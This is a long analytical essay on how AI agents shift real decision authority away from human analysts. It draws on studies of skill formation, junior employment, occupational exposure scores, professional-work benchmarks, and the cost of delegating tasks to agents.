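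The agent's influence on judgement can also go unnoticed when its error rate is low. Both options for each choice were defensible, so a reviewer looking for mistakes will find none in either. Turner worries about analyses that look sound because the code and calculations are right, but whose results depend on choices the author barely considered.

### Choices that pass as execution

The classifier in the session study records who appears to have made a decision, while the trial shows what would have happened if the agent had favoured something else, which nobody can learn from a transcript. When an agent proposes a measure and an analyst approves it, a classifier could reasonably credit either of them with the decision. If the analyst adopts the agent's argument and then types the instruction, the transcript gives even more reason to credit the analyst.

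People are recorded as making 70% of the planning decisions, but that includes decisions they approved that did not originate with them. If the agent's preferences had as much influence in ordinary sessions as in the trial, people would have settled only 28% of those decisions independently of the agent, or about 20% of all planning decisions. The true share is surely higher, and probably much higher, because most sessions begin with a request that the person brought to the agent, such as fixing a particular fault, and the trial deliberately chose questions on which reasonable people could go either way.

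The line between planning and execution causes a separate problem. The classifier treats the choice of programming language as execution, which is sensible for most software. But Nesta, a British innovation charity, found that the choice of language changed what its AI analyst measured. When asked to analyse a survey using R, the agent reported effects for individuals every time, but when it used Python, it reported effects for the population as a whole. Nesta considers both measures defensible, but says the agent chose between them based on the most popular libraries in each language, when it should have chosen based on the research question.

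An analyst who says "use Python" might therefore change the question without knowing it. A classifier would record the instruction as one execution decision by a person and could easily miss the decision about what to measure. It would also misclassify the filter that leaves out paused accounts as execution.

Nesta's agent also reanalysed an earlier study, in which different modelling choices moved the main result by up to 100%. The original human team had concluded that the data violated the model's core assumptions. None of the agent's runs reached that conclusion, so a person relying on them would not have learned that they had to decide whether to use the model at all.

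Anthropic suggests watching whether expertise makes less difference to success, as a sign that models are starting to supply the judgement that people now bring. The trial is a reason to doubt that this would work. Experts could keep succeeding more often because they write clearer instructions and catch more errors, even while their agents decide what to measure.

### Formal and real authority

Economists had a way to describe this situation before AI agents existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. A superior may have the right to choose a project but approve whatever a subordinate proposes because the subordinate knows more about the options.

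In their model, the superior learns which project is best with probability E, and the subordinate learns it with probability e. An informed superior decides alone. An uninformed one accepts the subordinate's proposal, provided their interests are close enough. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

(1 − E) × e

If the superior has a 30% chance of being informed and the subordinate an 80% chance, the subordinate effectively decides 56% of the time, although the superior signs every decision.

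The cooperative's board had formal authority over the advisory service, but it relied on an analyst's estimate, and the agent had mostly settled the choices of method behind that estimate. Real authority had passed down two levels without anyone giving up a right to decide. Approving a subordinate's proposal can be sensible, and some of the analysts may have judged that the agent knew more than they did. But neither option was clearly better on these choices, so the agent had no superior knowledge of the right answer.

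### What a busy person leaves to the machine

Agrawal and colleagues apply the idea to machines in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a person is responsible for many kinds of decision and can override the machine in any of them, but the more kinds they watch, the less well they judge each one. The person therefore watches only the decisions where judgement is worth most, and the machine has real authority over the rest.

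Suppose an analyst is responsible for four decisions, and in each one the agent has missed a problem. The problems would cost $10,000, $6,000, $3,000 and $1,000. The analyst starts with the most expensive, and checking more decisions makes the analyst less likely to spot any given problem.

| Decisions checked | Chance of spotting each problem | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $9,000 |
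| 2 | 70% | $11,200 |
| 3 | 50% | $9,500 |
| 4 | 40% | $8,000 |

The analyst should check only two decisions. If they gave the third the same attention as those two, they would have a 70% chance of catching its $3,000 problem, so they would make a better decision than the agent. But checking all three would save only $1,500 on the third and lose $3,200 on the first two, because each would get less attention. Agrawal and colleagues prove more generally that people will leave some decisions to a machine even where their own judgement would improve them.

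They also find that when high-stakes decisions become more common, people leave the machine with real authority over a wider range of decisions. In the example, if the most expensive problem would cost $30,000 instead of $10,000, the analyst does best by checking only that decision, which saves an expected $27,000, compared with $25,200 for checking two. Better predictions can widen or narrow the range of decisions left to the machine, depending on whether people gain more from concentrating on the decisions they already watch or from watching others too.

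Limited attention can't fully explain the trial's results, because the analysts faced only four choices of method in about an hour and remembered most of what they had decided. The model also depends on people knowing where their judgement is worth most. The analysts may have thought the recommendation deserved the most care because the board had asked for it. But the choice of productivity measure could move the estimate by several percentage points, and they followed the agent on that choice more often than on any other.

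## Whether judgement depends on practice in execution

A firm that hands execution to AI can rely for years on the judgement of people who learned the work by doing it. Naur's group A, for example, could spot a bad change to the compiler because they had written it. If nobody in the next generation writes a compiler, separating judgement from execution might work in any given year but not over a career.

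According to a reply to Autor in *The AI Expertise Paradox* (Issues in Science and Technology), early-career professionals "developed judgment by wrestling with methods, data, and cases". "Judgment" is used broadly here too. Working with data may teach an analyst to tell whether a figure is right, which is evaluation, or to see which figures the board should care about, which is closer to judgement in the narrow sense. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns evaluation.

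### Operators who never ran the plant

The worry is older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed industrial plants and aircraft controlled by a computer while a person watched for faults. Designers automated normal operation because the computer did it better. They left the operator to take over when something went wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

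Experienced operators lose their skill when they stop controlling the plant by hand, and newcomers never acquire it. Bainbridge argued that knowledge of how a process behaves "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness", and that people taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will understand and remember little. The newcomers' problem was not apparent in the first automated plants because former manual operators monitored them. These operators were "riding on their skills", which their successors would not have.

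Bainbridge cited studies showing that experienced operators adjust a process more smoothly than inexperienced ones, but reported the point about later generations only as "some concern". The operators' skill was also in controlling the plant and diagnosing faults, not in deciding what the plant should make.

### How long a shortage takes to appear

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, turns this concern into a model with two equations. The first describes how a person's skill at evaluation changes from year to year:

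skill next year = (1 − δ) × skill this year + Φ(execution practice this year)

Here δ is the share of skill that fades each year, and Φ converts practice into new skill. Only work that people do themselves counts as practice. The second equation describes the number of senior evaluators:

seniors next year = (1 − d) × seniors this year + μ × entrants L years ago

where d is the share of seniors who leave each year, μ is the share of entrants who become senior, and L is the number of years that takes.

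Suppose a profession takes in 100 people a year, half of them become senior after ten years, and 5% of seniors leave each year. The number of seniors is steady at 1,000, because 50 arrive and 50 leave. If entry halves, nothing happens to that number for ten years. Then only 25 new seniors arrive each year, and after ten further years the number is

500 + 500 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 799

on its way to 500. For the first decade, employers save the cost of the missing juniors and have as many seniors as before.

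This decline would happen even if juniors learned nothing from their work, since a profession with fewer entrants eventually has fewer seniors. As Gan points out, the claim about practice also implies that each senior will be less skilled. That would be hard to see at first. Suppose everyone who becomes senior after the change is 20% less skilled, while the older seniors keep their skill. Twenty years after entry halved, about 599 of the 799 seniors would still be from the earlier cohorts, so average skill would have fallen by only 5%.

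Nobody has tested that prediction, because Gan's data end in 2025 and the affected cohorts are still junior. Some economic models also imply that it is wrong. Gan notes that in Ide and Talamàs's earlier work, people have a fixed amount of knowledge, so automating junior tasks can't reduce it. In Garicano's 2000 model, people invest in knowledge separately from their junior work, and automating routine problems may give them more reason to learn to handle unusual ones.

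The need for evaluators can also grow well before the supply shrinks. Gan looked at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where the number of papers under review rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026. Papers have still received about four reviews each since 2021, partly because the conference began requiring every submission to have an author registered as a reviewer. Reviewers' average confidence fell from 3.77 to 3.62 out of 5, mostly by 2023. A field can evidently find more reviewers quickly, but these records don't show how skilled the new ones are.

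### Learning to program with an AI assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI does some of the execution. Their randomised trial, run at Anthropic, involved 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year but didn't know Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, either by hand or with an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, mostly on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts.

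The people who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in a hundred trials. The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors, the skill people most need for checking code written by AI. AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic also watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had worked.

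| How people used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Left all the code to it | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 22 | 35% |
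| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above those who had no AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. Participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so these averages don't show that AI does no harm to people who ask it to explain things. Anthropic makes no causal claim about these groups, some of which are very small.

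The quiz came straight after the task, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap would last or grow over years of work. The quiz also tested whether people understood the code, and had no questions about whether the features were worth building.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar experiment with logic puzzles, in which people could ask for AI help only in the second of three phases. They asked more often when help was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. Here too, people chose whether to ask, so those who did may already have been struggling. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find better performance with AI but flat or lower ability without it, though the results depend heavily on how the AI is set up. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning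 at scale, because firms' data on AI use don't record what anyone has learned.

### Who pays for the practice

Learning on the job also requires an employer willing to pay for it. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. That income helps cover the cost of training someone who may later leave for a competitor. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate loses the practice and the firm loses the income that helped pay for the training.

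Garicano and Luis Rayo model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that AI makes the simplest junior work worthless but can also make fully trained people more productive. The outcome depends on how much a fully trained person produces relative to a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If that ratio is above e (about 2.718), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

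A simple version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose trainees give the firm everything they produce and can leave at any time. They stay only if waiting is worthwhile, which means that their output has to grow at the interest rate, r. If output starts at F and reaches C, training lasts ln(C/F)/r years. Growth and interest cancel out, so in today's money the firm receives F for each of those years, or in total

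F × ln(C/F) / r

This is highest when C/F equals e. If a fully trained person produces $300,000 a year and the interest rate is 10%, the firm would start trainees at about $110,000 and train them for ten years, and the training would be worth $1.1 million. If AI makes anyone who produces less than $250,000 not worth employing, training lasts under two years and is worth about $456,000, which may not cover the cost of providing it. But if AI also raises a fully trained person's output to $700,000, C/F is 2.8 and training pays again.

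In *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) call entry-level tasks "the curriculum" through which workers learn. They find that an economy where people learn a lot at work can end up in either of two states. In one, skilled managers use AI to create new kinds of work for juniors to learn from, and cheaper AI increases learning. In the other, firms automate so much entry-level work that few people become skilled managers, and cheaper AI pushes learning towards zero. A single firm has little reason to prevent this, because the people it trains may become managers at other firms. Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising the creation of new ones, since a tax on AI itself would discourage both.

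Both models assume that juniors learn by working. They show how firms could provide too little of that work, but they are not evidence of how much juniors learn from it.

### Fewer junior jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and most of the change comes from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them.

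Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms instead of occupations, using the résumés of 65 million US workers. They classified a firm as adopting AI if it advertised jobs for people to integrate it. According to Gan's summary, junior employment at these firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023, again through slower hiring, while senior employment showed no break.

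Remote work may explain much of the fall in junior hiring in occupations exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia for *The Broken Ladder*. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. When each is analysed alone, high exposure to AI or to remote work predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that supervising a junior remotely takes more of a senior colleague's time and that the junior learns more slowly.

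The timing gives the remote-work explanation some support. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs began to diverge in 2021–22, before ChatGPT was released, and that the release brought no break in the trend. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found persists after they account for remote work, has kept widening, and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. They don't claim that AI caused the gap, because it shrinks when they account for education and is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Remote work and AI could also both be causes. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work split junior jobs into separate pieces that AI could then take over.

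These studies count jobs and do not test whether judgement, or even evaluation, is getting worse. In Gan's second equation, a fall in hiring means fewer seniors later, whether AI or remote work caused it, but the equation does not predict how good those seniors will be. A firm could hire as many juniors as ever and let AI do their work, and the juniors would learn less without any change in the hiring data. It could also hire half as many, give them harder work, and end up with better seniors.

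### Learning without doing the work

People might learn what practice teaches by reviewing work instead of doing it. A trainee could review fifty customer counts made by AI in the time it takes to make five by hand, and so see more unusual cases. In Anthropic's trial, the two engineers who had AI write their code and then asked it questions until they understood the code got the best scores, which suggests that reviewing can work. But Anthropic suspects that people without AI learned to find errors by making and fixing their own, and a reviewer gets less of that practice.

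Bainbridge recommended simulators, or a short spell of manual control in every shift. Even a primitive simulator can teach how a process normally behaves, and a better one can give people experience of rare events. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to concentrate on general strategies. Similarly, an office simulator could teach an analyst to ask about paused accounts only if its designer already knew that they mattered. Such training is also expensive, and Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators so rarely intervene.

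AI could also give people faster feedback on work they still do themselves. The Slow Panic's *the apprenticeship cliff* describes a randomised trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests questions for human tutors to ask during a lesson. Their students became more likely to master the topic, and the tutors with the lowest previous ratings improved most. But the tutors could see the suggestions as they taught, so the result doesn't show that they would still teach better if the suggestions were taken away.

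An employer who looks only at finished work can't tell which trainees are learning. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, Yao (2026) points out that two people can produce the same work with AI but differ in the skill they have acquired. Contests with supervised, AI-free qualifying rounds seem to admit those who use AI alongside practice and exclude those who use it in place of practice. The data are observational, but they suggest that firms could check what their trainees have learned by occasionally having them work without AI.

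Researchers could test these substitutes directly by randomly assigning trainees in one profession to do the work by hand, review AI's work or practise on simulated cases, for the same number of hours over a year or more. All the trainees would then check unfamiliar work without AI. To test more than evaluation, some of that work would contain a choice that nobody had pointed out to them, such as whether to count a customer who has paused as one who has left. The researchers would record who noticed the choice and asked what the client cared about, and who only confirmed that the arithmetic was right.

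## Measuring how much of a job AI can take over

A training experiment of that kind would follow a few hundred people through one sort of work, but governments and employers want figures for whole occupations. They mostly use exposure scores, which estimate how many of a job's tasks AI could speed up. People often use these scores to estimate how much of a job AI can take over, although the scores' designers meant to measure something narrower.

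### From task statements to a score

The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which used the 19,265 task statements that O\*NET lists for 1,016 occupations. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 labelled each task by whether AI could at least halve the time needed without making the result worse. The label was E1 if a chatbot alone could do this, E2 if the model would need extra software built around it, and E0 if neither would be enough.

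An E1 task counts as 1 in the main version of the score, an E2 task as a half and an E0 task as nothing. Tasks that O\*NET calls core have twice the weight of supplemental ones, and the job's score is the weighted average:

score = sum of (weight × value) / sum of weights

With some invented labels, the analyst from the subscription company might look like this.

| Task | Label | Value | Weight |
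|---|---|---|---|
| Extract customer records | E2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Compute statistics | E1 | 1 | 2 |
| Prepare charts | E1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brief managers | E0 | 0 | 2 |

The score is 4/7, or 57%. It falls to 43% if tasks that need software nobody has built yet count as zero, and rises to 71% if they count in full. The same choice greatly changes the national estimate. By the human ratings, about 3% of US workers are in jobs with at least half their tasks exposed if E2 tasks count as zero, 19% if they count as a half, and 49% if they count as one.

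Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven newer models rate the tasks again. They found that this weight determines whether their index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores, and they call the choice of weight one "that no data can settle". Setting the weight is much like deciding, as an analyst, whether a paused customer has left.

### Where judgement drops out

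Task statements leave out who decides what to count, and the scoring rule obscures that decision further because it measures time. Suppose the customer count takes the analyst an hour, with five minutes spent choosing a definition and 55 minutes on the query and the slide. If AI cuts the 55 minutes to ten, the task takes 15 minutes and counts as fully exposed, although the analyst still chooses the definition that determines what the board does.

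Eloundou and colleagues knew that a person might still make the decision in an exposed task. In a worked example for their raters, they label an allergist prescribing medication E2 because a model can suggest diagnoses and write prescriptions, but they note that a human still has to make the final decision. They define exposure as a proxy for economic impact and don't distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one. Imas observes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that when people hear a job is 80% exposed, they nevertheless picture 80% of it disappearing.

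The measure leaves out judgement even though it requires equal quality, because Eloundou and colleagues count quality as equal if the person who receives the output wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. Directors who see on a slide that 4% of customers left can't tell that a different definition of leaving would have given 7%.

Mouchel and colleagues had their raters split each task into two to five parts and label the whole task by the part that takes the most time. This stops a quick, easily automated part from making a slow task look exposed. But it also stops a quick decision from making a task look less exposed, even when a lot depends on that decision.

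Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that a list of tasks may omit skills that competent work tacitly requires. If tasks describe most work poorly, they write, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". They also noticed that people and GPT-4 tended to get stuck on tasks where a rule or custom calls for human oversight, judgement or empathy.

Newer models have trouble with similar jobs. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yin and colleagues in which three recent models applied the original rules and produced average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. Lund and colleagues take this as early support for their view that the scores are least reliable where judgement and tacit knowledge matter most. The support is weak because such jobs are also hard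 to rate for other reasons, such as the physical work.

Agreement between different exposure scores can be misleading. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) presents a measure based on reinforcement learning, the method of training a model by rewarding successful attempts. Its scores correlate at about 0.91 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, but the correlation drops to about 0.4 when tasks that are physically impossible for AI are excluded. Some drop is normal when the remaining tasks are more alike, and the two scores measure different things. Still, much of the agreement seems to come from both measures giving low scores to physical tasks, which is little help to anyone studying office work.

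### Scoring tasks for execution and evaluation

Gan tried to measure the missing distinction between evaluation and execution directly, using a language model to score all 19,265 statements from 0 (pure evaluation) to 100 (pure execution) without showing it the occupation. The model separately scored whether AI could do each task to a professional standard.

| Task (shortened) | Execution score | AI capability score |
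|---|---|---|
| Compute payment schedules | 95 | 95 |
| Check finished work for spelling and grammar | 10 | 90 |
| Review manuscripts for publication | 5 | 82 |
| Clean shelves and tables | 100 | 2 |
| Visit patients to check on nursing care | 10 | 5 |

The model rates AI as capable of the tasks in both the second and third rows, which is a reason to doubt that evaluation will stay with people. Evaluation here also covers several different activities. Gan's instructions give a score of 5 to deciding which grant proposals to fund and 12 to inspecting welds against a specification. Choosing proposals involves judgement in the narrow sense, whereas inspecting welds means applying a standard that somebody else chose. The customer count would presumably score about as high as computing payment schedules, because the statement mentions only a calculation.

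To check the scores, Gan had four people rate 200 randomly chosen statements. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the average of the four ratings. This is close to the correlation of about 0.89 that a perfect measure would reach, given the noise in that average. The model also predicted the average of any three raters better than the fourth rater did.

Individual coders were much less reliable. On a scale where 1 means that coders agree exactly, one coder scored 0.48. Two coders differed by 24 points on the average statement, and they agreed on whether it was mainly execution, mainly evaluation or mixed only 58% of the time. The average of the four is more reliable because individual quirks partly cancel out. If r is the reliability of one coder, the reliability of the average of k coders is

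k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

which gives 0.79 for four coders.

### What the coders disagreed about

The coders disagreed about which tasks involve more execution, as well as about how high to score them. One gave an average score of 56 and another 74, but such differences don't explain why the correlation between two coders averaged only 0.52. A correlation stays the same if one coder adds 20 points to every score.

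Coders who classify the same task statement differently may have imagined different work. Given "prepare monthly customer reports", a coder who pictures a trainee filling in last month's template will call the task execution, while one who pictures a manager deciding what the board needs to see will call it partly evaluation. Each classification is right for some jobs. In that case the distinction between execution and evaluation is sound, but one line of text gives coders too little information to apply it.

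The coders may instead have understood the work equally well but disagreed about what to call it, as people might if they watched Quist draw the school. That would be a more serious problem for anyone who wants to divide a job along this line. Gan's audit can't be used to distinguish between these two explanations because it didn't measure what each coder imagined. A follow-up could give half the coders a paragraph about who does the task and what the result is for. If those coders agreed much more closely than the others, the short statements would be the cause of the disagreement.

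Averaging the scores doesn't settle the matter either, because a task might average 50 when everyone thinks it is half execution, or when two coders score it 100 and two score it 0. A firm might be able to split the first task in two, but it would have to find out what the worker does before trying to split the second. Two other language models agreed almost perfectly (0.99) on a separate sample of tasks. That shows models apply the instructions consistently, but people given the same definition did not.

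### Slower growth that began before ChatGPT

Gan's execution share, the average execution score for an occupation, partly overlaps with older measures. Among white-collar occupations, its correlation is 0.43 with routine work and −0.35 with AI capability. Surgeons, for example, do a lot of non-routine execution, and insurance underwriters do a lot of routine evaluation.

The execution share adds little to what O\*NET already records. Gan combined O\*NET's own ratings for activities such as inspecting, monitoring and judging quality into one measure, and used it to predict which white-collar occupations grew between 2019 and 2025. Adding the execution share explained only another 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points of the variation in growth. Gan accepts that the gain is modest, but argues that the main advantage is having execution and AI capability scored on the same tasks.

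Occupations that involve more execution have grown more slowly, but this started long before ChatGPT. The table compares white-collar occupations whose execution shares differ by ten percentage points.

| Period | Slower employment growth per year in the occupation with more execution |
|---|---|
| 2012–16 | 0.9% |
| 2016–19 | 1.4% |
| 2019–22 | 1.0% |
| 2022–25 | 1.4% |

There is no detectable break in the trend after 2022, but the test could have missed one because it would reliably detect only a change of at least about 0.9 points a year, nearly as large as the effect itself. About four-fifths of the effect over 2019–2025 comes from differences between broad families of occupations, such as office support and management, and what remains within families could easily be chance. Health care and management may have grown for reasons unrelated to how much evaluation they involve. So the results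 don't show that AI has started to take over execution and leave evaluation to people.

Using job advertisements, the economist David Deming found that the share of US jobs requiring decision-making rose from 6% in 1960 to 34% in 2018 (*The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job*, 2021). He also links the growth of such jobs to a rise in the age at which earnings peak, from the late thirties to the mid-fifties. But in his model, experienced workers make better decisions because they predict the results of their actions more accurately. Machines have become good at prediction, so people won't necessarily keep deciding what matters in jobs that require many decisions in his sense.

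### The same exposure with opposite results

Even a perfect count of the tasks AI can do would not show what happens to the people who do the remaining tasks. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two occupations that computers changed greatly. Both spent much of their time on routine record-keeping, so they would have had similar exposure scores.

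| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks remained. Computers took over the accounting clerks' simpler bookkeeping, and the remaining work was mostly problem-solving that requires training. Fewer people were qualified to do it, so pay rose and employment fell. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder tasks, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications. That left counting and shelving, which almost anyone can do, so more people entered the job and pay fell.

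They found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. Removing tasks that were inexpert for the occupation was associated with higher pay and lower employment, and removing expert tasks with lower pay and higher employment. They acknowledge that in the accounting case, clerks may instead have become so productive that firms needed fewer of them. Gan's execution-heavy occupations also had slower employment growth and faster wage growth, which would fit either explanation.

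If AI takes over the query and leaves analysts the choice of definition, whether they prosper depends on how few people can make that choice well. Autor and Thompson's measure of expertise might not detect this scarcity. They rate a task as expert if its description uses uncommon words that belong to a particular field, and they test the measure by showing that it predicts pay. A task described as "decide which customers matter most" would probably rank as inexpert because the words are all common, although getting it wrong could cost the company $400,000.

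Exposure scores also treat tasks as separate, so that automating one has no effect on how well the worker does the others. Imas describes a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that drops this assumption. A job has n tasks, its output is the quality of all of them multiplied together, and the quality of each is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. If AI takes over k tasks, the worker has more time for the rest. Output then rises if

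AI quality / worker's old quality > ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

For a job with four tasks, of which AI takes one, the right-hand side is 0.75³, or about 0.42. AI can therefore improve the result even if it is less than half as good as the worker at that task, because the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three.

This supports the hopeful view that AI will give people more time for judgement, but it assumes that judgement improves steadily with the time spent on it. An analyst with no director to ask may define "left" no better in an afternoon than in five minutes. But the model also implies, as Imas points out, that a firm has most to gain from automating the last task in a job, because it can save the whole salary only when no tasks are left. If judgement is that last task, firms will have a strong reason to automate it.

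### Estimates that hold the job still

Autor and Thompson assume that workers who stay in an occupation do all of its remaining tasks, so they in effect treat every job as a strong bundle. Gans argues that firms will often change which tasks make up a job instead, and that studies that ignore this can be wrong about whether AI raises or lowers pay.

Suppose two jobs have exposures of 20% and 60%, and that within the old jobs every ten points of exposure lowers pay by 1%. Pay should then fall by 2% in the first job and 6% in the second. But the firm also splits up the second job, and the specialists who now do its remaining tasks earn 7% more than they would have in the old role. Their pay ends up 1% higher. A researcher who compares the two jobs sees pay down 2% at low exposure and up 1% at high exposure, and concludes that each ten points of exposure raises pay by 0.75%. In general,

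estimated effect = effect within the old job + covariance(exposure, redesign effect) / variance(exposure)

The last term is 1.75% here, which turns −1% into +0.75%. If firms had merged the surviving tasks into broad jobs that paid less, the estimate would have been too negative. Gans argues that nobody can tell the direction of the error from exposure alone, so researchers have to observe how firms redraw the jobs.

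In his essay on the subject, Gans still considers exposure scores a good guide to where to look. He recommends pairing them with records of how people spend their time before and after adopting AI, measures of the quality of the remaining work, and job advertisements that show new specialist roles. These would show whether an analyst now spends the day on definitions or only approves charts, but not who really chose the definitions, which was hard to establish even from full transcripts of people working with Claude Code.

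### Tests of professional work

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems by having AI do the work instead of asking raters to imagine it. For OpenAI's GDPval (2025), experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or building a spreadsheet. Other professionals then compared a model's output with a person's without knowing which was which. In the first results, published in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional on just under half of the tasks. OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

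The Remote Labor Index, another test from autumn 2025, gave a very different impression. Developed by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, it measures whether a client would accept AI's work on real freelance projects, including architectural drawings and animated videos. Lund and colleagues note that AI agents completed only 2.5% of the projects acceptably when the index was published. That figure is now more than a year old, so it doesn't show what models can do today.

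The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index were longer than the tasks in GDPval and involved more design, video and 3D work. The agents often failed in execution, handing in poor, incomplete or broken files, so the difference between the two tests isn't mainly about judgement. We therefore can't conclude from a low score on the Remote Labor Index that judgement is safe from automation, or from a high score on GDPval that machines have acquired it.

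In both tests, people had made many of the important decisions before the model started, including whether the problem was worth solving, what to hand in and which files were relevant. If the customer count were a test question, its author would probably write "count the accounts that moved to cancelled last quarter", since an ambiguous question is hard to mark. A model could then get full marks without discovering that paused accounts exist. GDPval leaves some room for judgement, because its graders choose the better of two pieces of work and can reward one that emphasises the right things.

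OpenAI tested how much the instructions matter by giving GPT-5 shortened versions that left out some of the context, and it did worse. Researchers could turn this into a rough measure of how much the test writer contributed, by comparing scores on a full brief with scores on a bare request. But professionals would also do worse with less information, so the comparison has to include them:

model's extra loss = (model's score, full − bare) − (professional's score, full − bare)

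If a model falls from 80% to 40% and a professional from 85% to 70%, the model's extra loss is 25 points. Both should be allowed to ask the client questions, since a good analyst would ask what the board means by "left". Some of the loss would come from missing facts rather than from not knowing the client's aims. Researchers could separate the two by removing only the statement of what the client cares about and keeping all the data.

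### Work without an answer key

Tests of coding and mathematics are easier to mark, and progress on them has been very fast. Kinniment and colleagues report that the time horizon of the best public models was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

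A 27-hour task requires many decisions about how to proceed, so these results are strong evidence that AI can handle long stretches of execution. But a task has a checkable answer only if someone has already decided what counts as done. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and use the results to train the model. Progress may have been slower where answers are harder to check. Newsroom America explains that this kind of training is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

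METR therefore added tasks that are hard to score, including the two mentioned at the start. Models still did worse than people on these, but Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the weakness may not last.

Designing a new AI evaluation is the closer of those two tasks to judgement in the narrow sense. The models' failure at it is better evidence about their judgement than a low score on a fully specified task. But METR's staff decided which designs were useful, and a design could fail because it was technically poor, not because it measured the wrong thing. Counting only useful designs also hides progress, since a model that went from hopeless to nearly useful would score zero both times. METR could learn more by mixing the models' designs with some by junior researchers and having staff rate the choice of question separately from the quality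 of the design.

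## Deciding which work to hand to an automated system

A manager deciding whether to assign this week's report to an agent needs an estimate for that task, not a score for an occupation. Using the agent still takes staff time, mainly to instruct it, check its output, and sometimes do the work anyway.

Suppose that doing a task oneself costs 100. An agent's attempt costs 5 and checking it costs 20. In 30% of cases the result is unusable and the person has to do the whole task by hand, which adds 30 on average. Handing it over then costs

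5 + 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 55

Now suppose that the person finds out what they want only by looking at results, and that this takes three rounds of output and checking:

3 × (5 + 20) + 0.3 × 100 = 105

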